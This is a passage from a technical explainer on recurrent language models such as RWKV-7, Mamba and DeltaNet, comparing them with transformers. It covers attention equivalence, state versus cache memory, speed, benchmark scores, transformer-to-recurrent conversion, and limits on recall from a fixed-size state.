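Despite these differences, the output of a recurrent layer can take the same form as attention, a weighted sum of past values. Repeatedly substituting the update S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + v_t k_tᵀ into itself gives

    y_t = α_{t,1} v_1 + ... + α_{t,t} v_t
    α_{t,i} = k_iᵀ A_{i+1} A_{i+2} ... A_t q_t

α_{t,i} is the weight that token t gives to token i. In plain linear attention, it is the dot product of query and key. A forget gate scales each channel's term in that dot product by a product of decay factors. In RWKV-7, each A matrix both decays the state and erases information from it.

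Zimerman and colleagues extended this to the whole time-mixing layer, including the parts around the recurrence. In Mamba, the core weight is the product of a read vector, the decays between the two positions, and a write vector. A gate multiplies a row of the weight table by a number, and a short convolution blends neighbouring columns. The SiLU function is non-linear, but its factor σ(x) can be treated as another text-dependent multiplier. For RWKV-4, they started from the weights of the WKV average and left out the token shift on the values.

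Zimerman and colleagues mapped the weights between tokens for a 32-token prompt in a 430-million-parameter RWKV, a Mamba model, a Griffin model and a transformer. All four maps looked broadly similar, with clearer links between distant tokens in the deeper layers. RWKV's maps had distinct horizontal blocks, probably because the gate scales a whole row at a time. To make the maps comparable, the researchers took absolute values of the recurrent models' weights and rescaled them. This hides the negative weights that a linear read, unlike softmax, can give to tokens.

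The maps help explain what a model relied on. In a test with image classifiers, Zimerman and colleagues hid pixels from most to least important according to each map and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy averaged 13.3 per cent with the maps of a Mamba-based model and 20.7 per cent with a transformer's attention maps, so the Mamba maps were better at finding the pixels that mattered. Leaving out the convolution, one of the surrounding parts, cut the maps' accuracy at outlining objects from 79.6 to 70.0 per cent.

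The two operations are still not equivalent, because they compute the weights differently. In softmax attention, the ratio of the weights on two past tokens depends only on the query and their two keys. In a recurrent model, it also depends on every token that arrived afterwards. In the delta rule example, the query (1, 0) would give the first token a weight of 1 before the second write. The second write, made before any query arrives, multiplies the state by the identity matrix minus the outer product of the second token's key (0.6, 0.8) with itself, which reduces that weight to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The second token gets a weight of 0.6, so the output is 0.64 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 18.4.

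The fixed state also limits which attention weights are possible. After any point in the text, the outputs depend on earlier tokens only through the state at that point, which has 64 key channels per head in RWKV-7. The formula for α_{t,i} splits into a part that depends on the earlier token and a part that depends on the later one, each with 64 numbers. In each head, the weights of all later tokens over the earlier ones are therefore combinations of at most 64 patterns. Copying a 1,000-token passage exactly requires 1,000 different patterns, each with all its weight on one token. One softmax head can produce them, while a recurrent layer has to spread the copying across many heads and let some weight fall on other tokens.

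### Imperfect retrieval in transformers

In practice, transformers fall short of this ideal because softmax gives every record some weight, and in a long text the small weights add up. If the right record has a score of 10 and 1,000 others have a score of 0, the right one gets 96 per cent of the total weight. With 100,000 others, it gets 18 per cent. A score of 20 would raise that to more than 99.9 per cent, so the model has to learn larger gaps between scores as texts get longer.

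The position signal can also fail at unfamiliar distances, leaving the model unable to find the right record even though the cache holds every one. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a softmax model trained on windows of 4,096 tokens. It copied 95 per cent of a 2,048-token passage, the longest that fits in the window along with its copy, but only 33 per cent of a 4,096-token passage. After further training on copying, its accuracy was perfect up to 4,096 tokens but only 3 per cent at 8,192. A DeltaNet with the same extra training still copied 62 per cent at 16,384 tokens. Softmax still did better within the trained range, and its lead in ordinary text was largest when an exact cue pointed to a distant mention.

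Many systems also avoid keeping the whole cache. A sliding window stores only the latest few thousand records, which is a stricter recency bias than decay because older records have no weight at all. Other systems compress the cache by choosing which records to drop, often before the question arrives. *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) proposes a way to guess which records a question will need. The model writes questions that a reader is likely to ask and answers each by quoting the document, and the system keeps the records used in the process. When the researchers built this rehearsal from the true answers, keeping 5 per cent of the cache matched the performance of the full cache on a benchmark of long documents.

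A compressed cache has the same problem as a recurrent state, because the model must choose what to keep before it sees the question. Cache compression can use the whole document to make that choice, whereas a recurrent model has to decide token by token. The records kept in the cache also stay separate, so a later query can still pick out one of them exactly.

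## What does a fixed state save, and how good are the models?

Engineers compress the key-value cache because it takes up so much memory. RWKV-7 2.9B, the largest model in the RWKV-7 paper, gives a sense of how much a fixed state saves. It has 32 layers of 2,560 channels, with 40 heads in each layer:

    matrix states      32 × 40 × 64 × 64  =  5,242,880
    token shift        32 × 2 × 2,560     =    163,840
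    whole state                              5,406,720

    cache per token    32 × 2 × 2,560     =    163,840

The last line is for a transformer of the same shape, whose cache reaches the size of RWKV's state after 33 tokens, or about two sentences. The 33-token figure is the same for every RWKV-7 model with 64-channel heads, whatever its depth or width.

At two bytes per number, the state takes 10.8 MB however long the text is. The cache would take 5.4 GB after 16,384 tokens, and after about 18,000 it would take more memory than the model's 2.9 billion parameters.

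Many transformers, including the Qwen models, shrink the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. If eight heads share, the break-even point moves to 264 tokens, and a single chat of 1,000 tokens needs only about 41 MB, little next to the 5.9 GB of parameters. RWKV's saving becomes important with long texts and many users. A server handling 32 conversations of 16,384 tokens each would need about 21 GB for the shared caches and 0.35 GB for RWKV states.

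A fixed state is harder to rewind than a transformer's cache. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects the last three, a transformer deletes their entries from its cache. A recurrent model has blended those tokens into its state, so it must go back to a copy saved before the draft. The RWKV project warns users of its newer models about this.

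### Speed

Peng and colleagues timed RWKV-7's recurrence alone on an Nvidia H100 processor, using eight texts of about 16,000 tokens each and 4,096 channels. The forward pass, which computes the outputs, took 7.9 milliseconds, compared with 33.9 milliseconds for Flash Attention 3, a heavily optimised program for softmax attention. In training, RWKV-7 also has to save states, which raises its forward pass to 11.2 milliseconds, and the backward pass that computes the error signals takes another 22.5. Together, the two passes take about as long as attention's forward pass alone.

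Scaled down to shorter sequences, linearly for RWKV and quadratically for attention, the two forward-pass times would be equal at about 4,000 tokens, although fixed overheads would shift that point. The timings also leave out channel-mixing and the matrix multiplications that produce keys and values. Those take about as long in either kind of model, so the speedup is smaller for a whole model than for the recurrence alone.

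Goldstein and his co-workers timed whole models. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, replaced the attention layers of a 32-billion-parameter transformer with layers based on RWKV-7 and left the other layers the same shape. They then sent 32 requests at once to a single H100:

| Tokens read | Tokens written | With RWKV-7 layers | Transformer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 256 | 86.5 s | 139.5 s | 1.6× |
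| 7,000 | 1,000 | 148.7 s | 411.7 s | 2.8× |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 229.6 s | 783.0 s | 3.4× |

The advantage grows with the number of tokens written, since the transformer has to fetch its cache from memory for each one. The set-up probably also favours the recurrent model, because the parameters, at two bytes each, fill about 64 GB of the card's 80 GB and leave little room for 32 caches. A smaller model on the same card might show a smaller gap.

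During training, RWKV-7 needs more memory than attention. Flash Attention 3 stores the equivalent of 10 variables, each with one number per channel per token. These are the query, key, value and output, their four gradients, and some working space. RWKV-7 stores the equivalent of 18, made up of seven variables, seven gradients, and a copy of the state every 16 tokens, which takes as much memory as four more variables. For eight texts of 1,024 tokens, RWKV-7 uses about 1.15 GB per layer, while Flash Attention 3 uses about 0.64 GB.

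The code that trained the released models needs even more, the equivalent of 24 variables, because it calculates in 32-bit precision. Peng and colleagues chose it over the faster 16-bit version used for the timings above because the recurrence is sensitive to rounding. They also saw training proceed differently with the two versions.

### How good is RWKV-7 2.9B?

Peng and colleagues compared the model with transformers of about the same size on nine English tests and a set of multilingual ones. They also measured how well each model compressed texts created after January 2025, which could not have been in the training data. A language model can be used to compress text because text it assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits to store. The compression figures below give the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

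| | RWKV-7 2.9B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine English tests | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 55.0 | 65.7 | 56.5 |
| Average of multilingual tests | 61.1 | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| New fiction | 10.48% | 11.23% | 10.90% |
| New Python code | 5.16% | 4.15% | 4.15% |
| New C++ code | 4.88% | 4.12% | 4.59% |
| Average of seven kinds of new text | 7.74% | 7.66% | 7.57% |

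RWKV-7 beat Qwen on six of the nine English tests, mostly those that involved common sense, science or predicting the last word of a passage. It scored well below Qwen on MMLU. It also compressed Python files less well, producing files 24 per cent larger than Qwen's, but it compressed fiction better.

Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens and RWKV-7 on 5.6 trillion, but this doesn't show that the recurrent model learns three times as much per token. RWKV-7's developers did not have the resources to train from scratch and had at most 96 processors. They took an RWKV-6 model that had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, converted its parameters to the RWKV-7 format, and trained it on 3.1 trillion more. The data for the two stages overlapped, so the model trained on some documents two or three times. The Qwen2.5 and RWKV-7 teams also chose different mixtures of text. The comparison also depends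 on the choice of tests, since a single average gives MMLU the same weight as a test of physical common sense.

The improvement over RWKV-6 is just as hard to attribute, because the developers changed the architecture, the training data and the amount of training between the two models. RWKV-6 3B scored 28.3 on MMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, and RWKV-7 scored 55.0. In the earlier comparison of small models trained on the same text, RWKV-7 led by less than a point.

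Later versions of the 2.9B model suggest that training data limited the original's performance. On the RWKV project's evaluation page, a November 2025 version with the same number of parameters scores 61.3 on MMLU. It compresses a collection of new texts to 7.49 per cent of their size, compared with 7.80 for the original and 7.72 for Qwen2.5-3B. It compresses Python code to 4.47 per cent, which is better than the original's 5.07 but worse than Qwen's 4.11.

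The models can also fail to remember a prompt's first token if the prompt doesn't begin with the special marker that separates documents in training. A test that omits this marker could therefore underrate them.

### The larger models of 2025 and 2026

The project has since trained RWKV-7 models with 7.2 and 13.3 billion parameters. AlphaNeural's *rwkv7 g1*, a copy of the developer's notes, lists 32 layers for the 7.2B and 61 for the 13.3B, with 4,096 channels per layer in both. The 13.3B's state has about 16.5 million numbers, nearly twice as many as the 7.2B's. According to the notes, models labelled G0 were trained for less than one full pass over the training collection, because a full pass takes a lot of compute for a large model, and those labelled G1 were trained for more than one.

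The scores on the project's evaluation page are for versions from late 2025:

| Test | 1.5B | 2.9B | 7.2B | 13.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, direct answer | 50.5 | 61.3 | 65.1 | 76.5 |
| MMLU, reasoning first | 54.2 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 82.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 58.5 | 77.3 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 29.8 | 48.2 | 67.8 | 76.8 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 42.1 | 51.0 | 58.0 | 68.9 |

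The 7.2B and 13.3B models in this table are G0 versions, and the two smaller models are G1. This may explain why the 7.2B scores only four points higher than the 2.9B on MMLU, despite having more than twice the parameters.

New versions have come out every few months since. By spring 2026, BlinkDL's *rwkv7-g1*, the project's official collection of model files, included April versions of the 7.2B and 13.3B models, both trained for more than one full pass over the data, on texts of 8,192 tokens. The August versions of all four sizes, listed in rwkv-rs' *rwkv7-g1-st*, were trained on texts of 16,384 tokens. The 30 September versions, which HaloWang distributes in *RWKV Weights* for the project's chat app, were trained on texts of 25,600 tokens. They include compressed copies of models up to 7.2B for iPhones, where a fixed-size state is especially useful.

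The models in the RWKV-7 paper had no instruction tuning, and the paper reports that step-by-step reasoning was barely explored for lack of a suitable reinforcement learning set-up. Newer models learn some instruction following and reasoning during pretraining, because the developers mix instructions, conversations and reasoning examples into the web pages and code. Users can ask for shorter or longer reasoning, or have the model call outside tools. The project still describes the August models as base models, meant for further training, and does not claim that they are safe assistants. Its description of the August 7.2B model gives no benchmark scores.

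These models predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. The 13.3B RWKV model compresses new text to 6.843 per cent of its original size on average, and Qwen3-14B-Base compresses it to 6.845 per cent. RWKV compresses fiction, news and encyclopedia articles better, but its compressed code is about 17 per cent larger than Qwen's.

The gap is wide on mathematics. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scores 96.4 per cent on MATH-500 when it reasons at length, 20 points above a 13.3B RWKV model with three times the parameters. Much of this gap probably comes from training after pretraining, since Qwen3-4B is a finished reasoning model and the RWKV model is a base model.

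The strongest open models are also much larger. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* compares American models of 65 to 975 billion parameters on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The best two score just above 80. RWKV's published tests cover areas such as exam questions and school mathematics, not command-line work. RWKV has 13.3 billion parameters and hasn't had comparable training as an agent, so it would probably score far lower.

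### Converting trained transformers

A trained transformer can be converted into a large recurrent model without a full training run. It already has most of what a recurrent model of the same shape needs, since only the attention layers differ. RADLADS, a conversion method by Goldstein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RWKV-7, copies the transformer's parameters and then completes the conversion in three steps.

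1. Put a recurrent layer beside each attention layer, give both the same input, and train the recurrent one to produce the same output. This takes about 100 million tokens. The attention layers then go.
2. Train the whole model to give the same probabilities for the next token as the original, on another 250 to 700 million tokens.
3. Train it on longer texts, of about 16,000 tokens, without the original model. An alternative version of step 2 with texts of 4,096 tokens largely makes this step unnecessary.

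The copied parameters include the query, key, value and output matrices, and the query matrix becomes the receptance matrix. The conversion needs less than 0.005 per cent as many tokens as the original model's training. On eight processors, converting a 7-billion-parameter model took about seven hours, and converting a 72-billion-parameter model took under three days and cost less than 2,000 dollars. The larger converted model, based on RWKV-6, has more than five times as many parameters as the largest RWKV model trained from scratch.

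Goldstein and colleagues had to adapt the RWKV layers when converting transformers. Normalising each head's output made training unstable in models of about 14 billion parameters or more, so they scaled the keys instead. Token shift gave no benefit in the RWKV-7 version, although it helps when a model is trained from scratch. They suspect the conversion is too short for the model to learn to use parts the transformer lacked.

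On knowledge and common-sense tests, the converted models score close to the original transformers. The 7B model with RWKV-7 layers scores 68.2 on MMLU, compared with 71.7 for the original, and the 72B model scores 77.5, compared with 83.4. On several other tests, the converted models match or slightly beat the originals.

The update rule made a clear difference. Starting from the same 7B transformer, the model with plain linear attention scored 54.9 on MMLU, the one with the RWKV-6 layer 66.1 and the one with the RWKV-7 layer 68.2. This comparison is more informative about the rules than the one between RWKV-7 and Qwen, because the rest of each model, including its knowledge, came from the same source.

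Converted models did much worse on tasks that require many exact steps. One 7B model solved 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems after conversion, against 86 per cent before, and half of a set of programming exercises, against 80 per cent. It also lost most of its ability to find details in long texts. Goldstein and colleagues converted a reasoning transformer, Qwen3-8B, and tested both versions on mathematics problems. Doubling the maximum answer length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the original's accuracy from 41 to 60 per cent, but the converted model's only from 26 to 28 per cent.

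Raje and colleagues trace such failures partly to the training text. A conversion like RADLADS trains the student only on text it did not write. When the student makes a mistake in its own answer, the mistake enters its state and affects everything that follows, and the student has not been trained to recover. They therefore added a stage in which the student writes continuations of up to 32,000 tokens and the original transformer grades every token. With about 3 billion training tokens in total, their versions of Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model MiMo scored 92 and 94 per cent on MATH-500, against 96 and 97 for the originals.

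These students are hybrids, with softmax attention in 9 of their 36 layers and Gated DeltaNet in the other 27. Their caches still grow, at a quarter of the original rate, and the nine attention layers can look up any earlier token exactly. The experiment shows that a model can do most of its mixing through fixed-size states and still reason well. A fully recurrent student might not recover as much.

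## How much can a fixed state remember, and do trained models use it?

Recurrent models often fail to find details in long texts, whether researchers convert them from transformers or train them from scratch. The state may run out of room, or it may have room that ordinary training never teaches the model to use. The limit on the state's capacity has a short proof.

### The counting argument

Suppose a recurrent model reads a text and then has to write it out again. Once it has read the last token, all it has left of the text is its state. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B different values. If the model always writes the likeliest next token, each of these values leads to exactly one output, so the model can reproduce at most 2^B different texts. There are V^n possible texts of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, so copying all of them requires

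    2^B ≥ V^n,   which means   B ≥ n · log2(V)

For example, the letters a and b make eight different three-letter texts. A state of 2 bits has only four values, so at least four of the eight texts will be recalled incorrectly. A random letter from an alphabet of 26 takes 4.7 bits to store, and a random token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proves that a model with a fixed state of B bits fails to copy at least a share 1 − 2^B / V^n of random texts, where n is the text's length in tokens and V is the vocabulary size. A state one bit too small fails on at least half of these texts, and a state ten bits too small fails on at least 99.9 per cent. The bound holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so a better update rule cannot get around it.

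Transformers also need memory to copy text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a small transformer that copies random texts using close to the minimum memory. Its cache grows as it reads, whereas a recurrent state has a fixed size and must be large enough from the start to hold the whole text.

Real text takes less room than random text, because a model that predicts well has to store only what it could not have guessed. The 340-million-parameter transformer that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained has a loss of 2.39 nats, or about 3.4 bits, on most tokens. A random token from its vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. A perfect encoder could therefore fit about four times as much ordinary text as random text into the same state.

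### Copying and looking up, in small models

Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that works like an induction head, except that it looks up the last few tokens it has written instead of only the last one. It makes mistakes only if a run of that length occurs twice in the original. In 1,000 random letters, the chance that any run of six letters repeats is below 0.4 per cent.

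"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" trained models to copy strings of random letters. The transformers and Mamba models had about 160 million parameters each, and the LSTM had 40 million because larger ones were hard to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model, and the LSTM never learned the task. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, and were then tested on strings of up to 1,000. The recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than 50, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. A string counted as correct only if every letter was right, which makes any decline look steeper.

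The counting argument does not explain these results. A string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each, and the state of a Mamba model of this size holds far more. Jelassi and colleagues similarly note that 1,000 such numbers have enough bits for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The recurrent models had enough capacity but were slow to learn to use it, and what they learned on short strings did not carry over to longer ones.

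Pretrained language models showed a similar gap. Pythia transformers clearly beat Mamba models of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt, although Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text.

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extended the counting argument from copying to lookup. A text contains n keys, each followed by a random value from a vocabulary of V, and the model has to return the right value for any key with a probability of at least 1 − ε. A state of B bits then allows at most

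    n ≤ B / ((1 − ε) · log2(V) − 1)

pairs. The proof uses a standard result of information theory, Fano's inequality, according to which recalling one value this reliably takes at least (1 − ε) · log2(V) − 1 bits of information about it. The values are independent, so these amounts add up, and their total cannot exceed B.

The triangle in the title consists of constant computation per token, a state of constant size, and recall that grows in proportion to the text. Zhou shows that no model can have all three. But the proof uses only the size of the state, so a constant-size state conflicts with growing recall even without a limit on computation. A model can combine the two only by keeping the raw text outside its state and rereading it when asked a question, which takes extra computation.

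Zhou's experiments provide little evidence about the bound. The models had two layers of 64 channels and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and the texts were at most 64 tokens long, enough for about 20 pairs. For the Mamba model with a state of 65,536 bits, the formula allows 18,724 pairs at 90 per cent accuracy, but the model managed one. Gated linear attention, with a state of the same size, managed nine pairs in texts of 32 tokens but only four in texts of 64 tokens. Limited storage can't explain that drop, since the model was using less than a thousandth of its limit in both cases.

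### What trained states hold

A more informative test of capacity is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR, which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in *Zoology* (2023). Each text begins with a list of random keys, each followed by a random value. Filler tokens follow the list, and some of the keys reappear among them. Each time one does, the model has to output its value. For example, if the list pairs a with 4 and b with 7, the model should output 7 after a later b. Since the pairs are random, the model can't have learned them during training, and since several keys reappear, it has to remember more than one pair.

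Peng and colleagues trained two-layer RWKV-7 models on this task. The accuracies below are the best of three learning rates:

| Channels | Numbers in the state | 64 pairs, 512 tokens | 128 pairs, 1,024 tokens | 256 pairs, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,192 | 98.4% | 95.0% | 72.9% |
| 128 | 16,384 | over 99% | over 99% | 95.0% |
| 256 | 32,768 | over 99% | over 99% | 99.0% |
| 512 | 65,536 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

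The smallest model answered correctly for 72.93 per cent of 256 pairs, or about 187. Peng and colleagues count 24 bits per pair, 12 for the key and 12 for the value, which makes about 4,481 bits in 8,192 numbers, or 0.55 bits per number. Counting the key is generous, because the test supplies it with every question and the model only has to produce the value. Counting only the values gives 0.27 bits per number.

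RWKV-7 also did well on the Mechanistic Architecture Design benchmark, a broader set of small synthetic tasks. It scored 100 per cent on both in-context recall and a noisy version of that task, while a transformer scored 94 and 87 per cent. These results suggest that a fixed state does not hurt recall when the material fits in it.

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how capacity grows with state size in plain linear attention and DeltaNet. They tested states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half keys and half values. Both models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Accuracy fell smoothly as the list got longer, which fits growing interference between keys better than a sudden limit on how many pairs the state can hold.

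The number of parameters made little difference. Among plain linear attention models with the same state size, 0.27 to 4.4 million parameters, and 1 to 16 heads, most stayed close to the same ratio. Gated models approached it too, but learned more slowly. Softmax attention solved every version of the test.

With a vocabulary of 32,768, plain linear attention retrieved one pair per 36 numbers in the state. This is about what we would expect if the state held a fixed number of bits. If half the vocabulary again serves as values, each value takes 14 bits instead of 12, so the 32 numbers needed per pair with the smaller vocabulary should rise to 32 × 14 / 12, or about 37. In both cases the state holds a little under 0.4 bits of value information per number, while a number stored in 32 bits could in principle carry about 80 times as much.

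Lindqvist and Orvieto then checked whether the ratio holds at a realistic size. A single layer of their language models has a state of 131,072 numbers, for which the ratio predicts about 3,600 pairs. They trained such layers directly on the task and gradually lengthened the list to 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

### Scaling up to a 2.9-billion-parameter model

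The matrix states of RWKV-7 2.9B contain 5,242,880 numbers. At 0.55 bits each, they would hold about 2.9 million bits, enough for 180,000 random tokens of 16 bits. If only the values count, the estimate halves to about 90,000 tokens. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying tests, single layers reproduced about one 12-bit token per 30 numbers, a rate that would give about 130,000 tokens of 16 bits here. The counting argument, with two bytes per number, gives an upper limit of 5.2 million tokens.

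These estimates are loose because they come from tests that were much easier than language modeling. The test models had one or two layers and were only tested on recall, so they could use the whole state for it. A language model also needs its state for grammar, topic and much else. The estimates also assume that 32 layers would each store something different, although nothing in ordinary training obviously makes them do so.

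Distance is another problem. Peng and colleagues tested MQAR on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Over 180,000 tokens, even a decay factor of 0.9999 would shrink stored content to about one 65-millionth of its original size, and later writes would also disturb it.

The released RWKV-7 2.9B model reliably finds a single key phrase hidden in repetitive text up to about 35,000 tokens, after which its performance degrades. The phrase needs perhaps a few dozen of the at most 2.9 million bits the state can hold, so lack of room can't explain the failure. The model must not have learned either to protect the phrase from later input or to retrieve it.

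### What ordinary training leaves out

Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models show how ordinary training falls short. Each has 340 million parameters in 20 layers and was trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, in windows of 4,096 tokens. One uses softmax attention, and the others replace it with DeltaNet, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet or KDA.

To find out where recall matters in ordinary text, they looked for rare pairs of neighbouring tokens that had already appeared in the same text. When the first token of such a pair returns, a model that remembers the earlier occurrence can predict the second. The pairs had to be rare in the training data, so that a model was unlikely to know them by heart. These tokens make up 1.7 per cent of the text. The table gives the loss in nats for softmax attention, and for the other models the difference from it:

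| Tokens | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Repeats of rare pairs | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Repeats, up to 511 tokens apart | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Repeats, 512 or more tokens apart | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |

On ordinary tokens, the recurrent models are about as good as the transformer, and KDA is slightly better. On repeated rare pairs, their loss is 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's, and the gap is larger when the earlier occurrence is far back. A loss 0.5 nats higher means that the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about 60 per cent of the probability the transformer gives it.

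The recurrent models fell further behind the softmax transformer when a rare token reappeared after the same word as the first time. For repeats at least 512 tokens apart, they trailed by 0.52 to 0.85 nats when the preceding word matched and by 0.02 to 0.20 nats when it differed. A matching word made the token easier to predict for every model, but it helped the transformer much more.

Question answering shows the same pattern. On four sets of questions about a supplied document, softmax and KDA both averaged about 30 per cent. Lindqvist and Orvieto then replaced the prompt with the four words that come just before the answer in the document. On TriviaQA, one of the four sets, this raised softmax's score from 50 to 84 per cent and KDA's from 50 to 70.

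Some of those answers could have come from general knowledge, so they also replaced the answer in the document with random words, such as "Syrup Check" for David Bowie. With the original prompt, softmax gave the planted answer 16 per cent of the time and KDA 14 per cent. With the four-word cue, softmax gave it 74 per cent of the time and KDA 60 per cent. A benchmark of ordinary questions can therefore understate how much worse a recurrent model's recall is than a transformer's.

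The table also suggests why training does so little to close the gap. Repeated rare pairs account for only 1.7 per cent of tokens, so closing the whole gap on them would lower a model's average loss of about 2.4 nats by only 0.002 to 0.004 nats. Almost any other small improvement in prediction would lower it as much.

The weakness is clearer in copying. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained DeltaNet a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the repetition. With 2,048 tokens it was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for softmax attention. With 4,096 tokens its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is about what it scored when it had never seen the passage.

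Additional training on copying raised accuracy on 4,096 tokens to 99.8 per cent, with the same state and architecture. After further training on longer passages, the model copied 16,384 tokens with 98 per cent accuracy and 32,768 with 77 per cent. But it lost much of its general ability, and its accuracy in predicting a passage it had not seen fell from 49 to 22 per cent.

These percentages are for a model that receives the correct previous token at every step, so its own mistakes cannot build up.

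### Teaching recall during language training

Training only on copying is impractical, so Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to strengthen recall while the model continues to learn ordinary language. At first they used them only in the last 20 per cent of training.

**Sentence repetition** copies passages of about 64 tokens to a later sentence boundary in the same training text. Copying 10 per cent of the tokens this way raises the share of repeated rare pairs from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent. The model still only predicts the next token, but remembering earlier text now helps more often.

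**Loss reweighting** gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts better with a long context. During training, the probability of the right token is computed once with the full text and once with a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full text makes the token more than about 2.7 times as likely, its weight in the loss is that ratio, up to a maximum of 5. Otherwise its weight is 1. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 gets a weight of 3, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1. The method can't help with a distant cue that the model has not begun to use, because the two probabilities are then the same.

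The table gives the results for KDA, the strongest recurrent model in these tests. Document extraction means finding a named piece of information in a document, and perplexity is averaged over two collections of ordinary text.

| Model and training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, sentence repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
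| KDA, loss reweighting | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both throughout training | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Repetition mostly helps with extraction, while reweighting helps with both tasks. Using both methods from the beginning of training works better than adding them at the end, and harms general language modelling about as much. The same was true in smaller models of 62 million parameters, where repetition in the last tenth of training raised accuracy on exact four-word cues by 8 points and repetition throughout raised it by 21, with the same small increase in loss.

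Giving repeated rare pairs five times the weight worked less well than comparing short and long contexts. It raised document extraction only from 21.0 to 23.6 per cent. The model improved a lot on the tokens that define the measure, but not much on the tasks the measure is meant to reflect.

With both methods, all four recurrent models predicted distant repeated pairs slightly better than the softmax model with standard training, which Lindqvist and Orvieto describe as closing the gap to standard softmax. But softmax also benefits from the new training. Compared with a softmax model given the same help, the recurrent models are still 0.22 to 0.34 nats worse on distant pairs, about a third less than the original gap of 0.33 to 0.56 nats.

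Better recall of single tokens also doesn't guarantee complete answers. In one test, the KDA model trained with both methods throughout had to find a number in ordinary prose. It gave the full number 99 per cent of the time in texts of about 2,000 tokens, 40 per cent at 4,000 and 97 per cent at 8,000. When it was given the correct earlier digits at each step, its accuracy was 100, 95 and 100 per cent. Forgetting over distance can't explain the drop at 4,000 tokens, because accuracy recovered at 8,000. The results suggest that the model kept the number but failed to start or finish the answer properly.

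### Storage or training?

Storage is the better explanation when a text contains more unpredictable detail than the state can hold. Even after direct training, a single DeltaNet layer missed 654 of 4,096 pairs, and in the smaller tests extra parameters barely changed the number of pairs a model could retrieve. A long enough phone book or log of random identifiers will exceed any fixed state, whatever the training method.

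For texts of a few thousand tokens, training matters more than state size. The state of Lindqvist and Orvieto's DeltaNet holds 2.6 million numbers across 20 layers. At 30 numbers per token, it would have room for about 87,000 random tokens, yet the model gained almost nothing from a 4,096-token passage until it was trained to copy. The 300-letter strings of Jelassi and colleagues are an even clearer example.

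The recurrent design, and not just the training, seems to make recall harder to learn, since softmax attention learned to copy from the same text without special help. One reason is per-channel decay, which did worst when single layers copied 4,096 random tokens. In KDA, 44 per cent of the channels had learned to lose half their content in less than one token, as had 31 per cent in gated linear attention. Almost all the other channels kept nearly everything.

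Channels that forget this fast are useless for copying a long passage, so the usable state is smaller than the nominal one. Plain linear attention, with all its channels, copied 3,743 tokens. If the fast channels contributed nothing, KDA would copy about 2,100 tokens and gated linear attention about 2,600. They copied 1,988 and 2,738. In this experiment, how the models learned to forget determined how much they could store, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

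It is uncertain how much of this carries over to RWKV, which Lindqvist and Orvieto did not test because its surrounding layers differ from their common design. The limit on storage applies to RWKV as to any fixed-state model. RWKV-7 also answered 73 per cent correctly at one pair per 44 numbers, which is not far from the ratio in their tests.

The findings about training are harder to apply to RWKV-7. Like KDA, it decays each channel separately, and its lowest decay factor of 0.545 halves a channel in little more than one token, so its channels could also end up split between remembering and forgetting. But the 2.9B model trained on several hundred times as much text as the 340-million-parameter models and may have learned to recall more. Training an RWKV-7 with and without repeated sentences would test this with fairly little compute.

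## What is lost as the text grows, and can the model choose what to keep?

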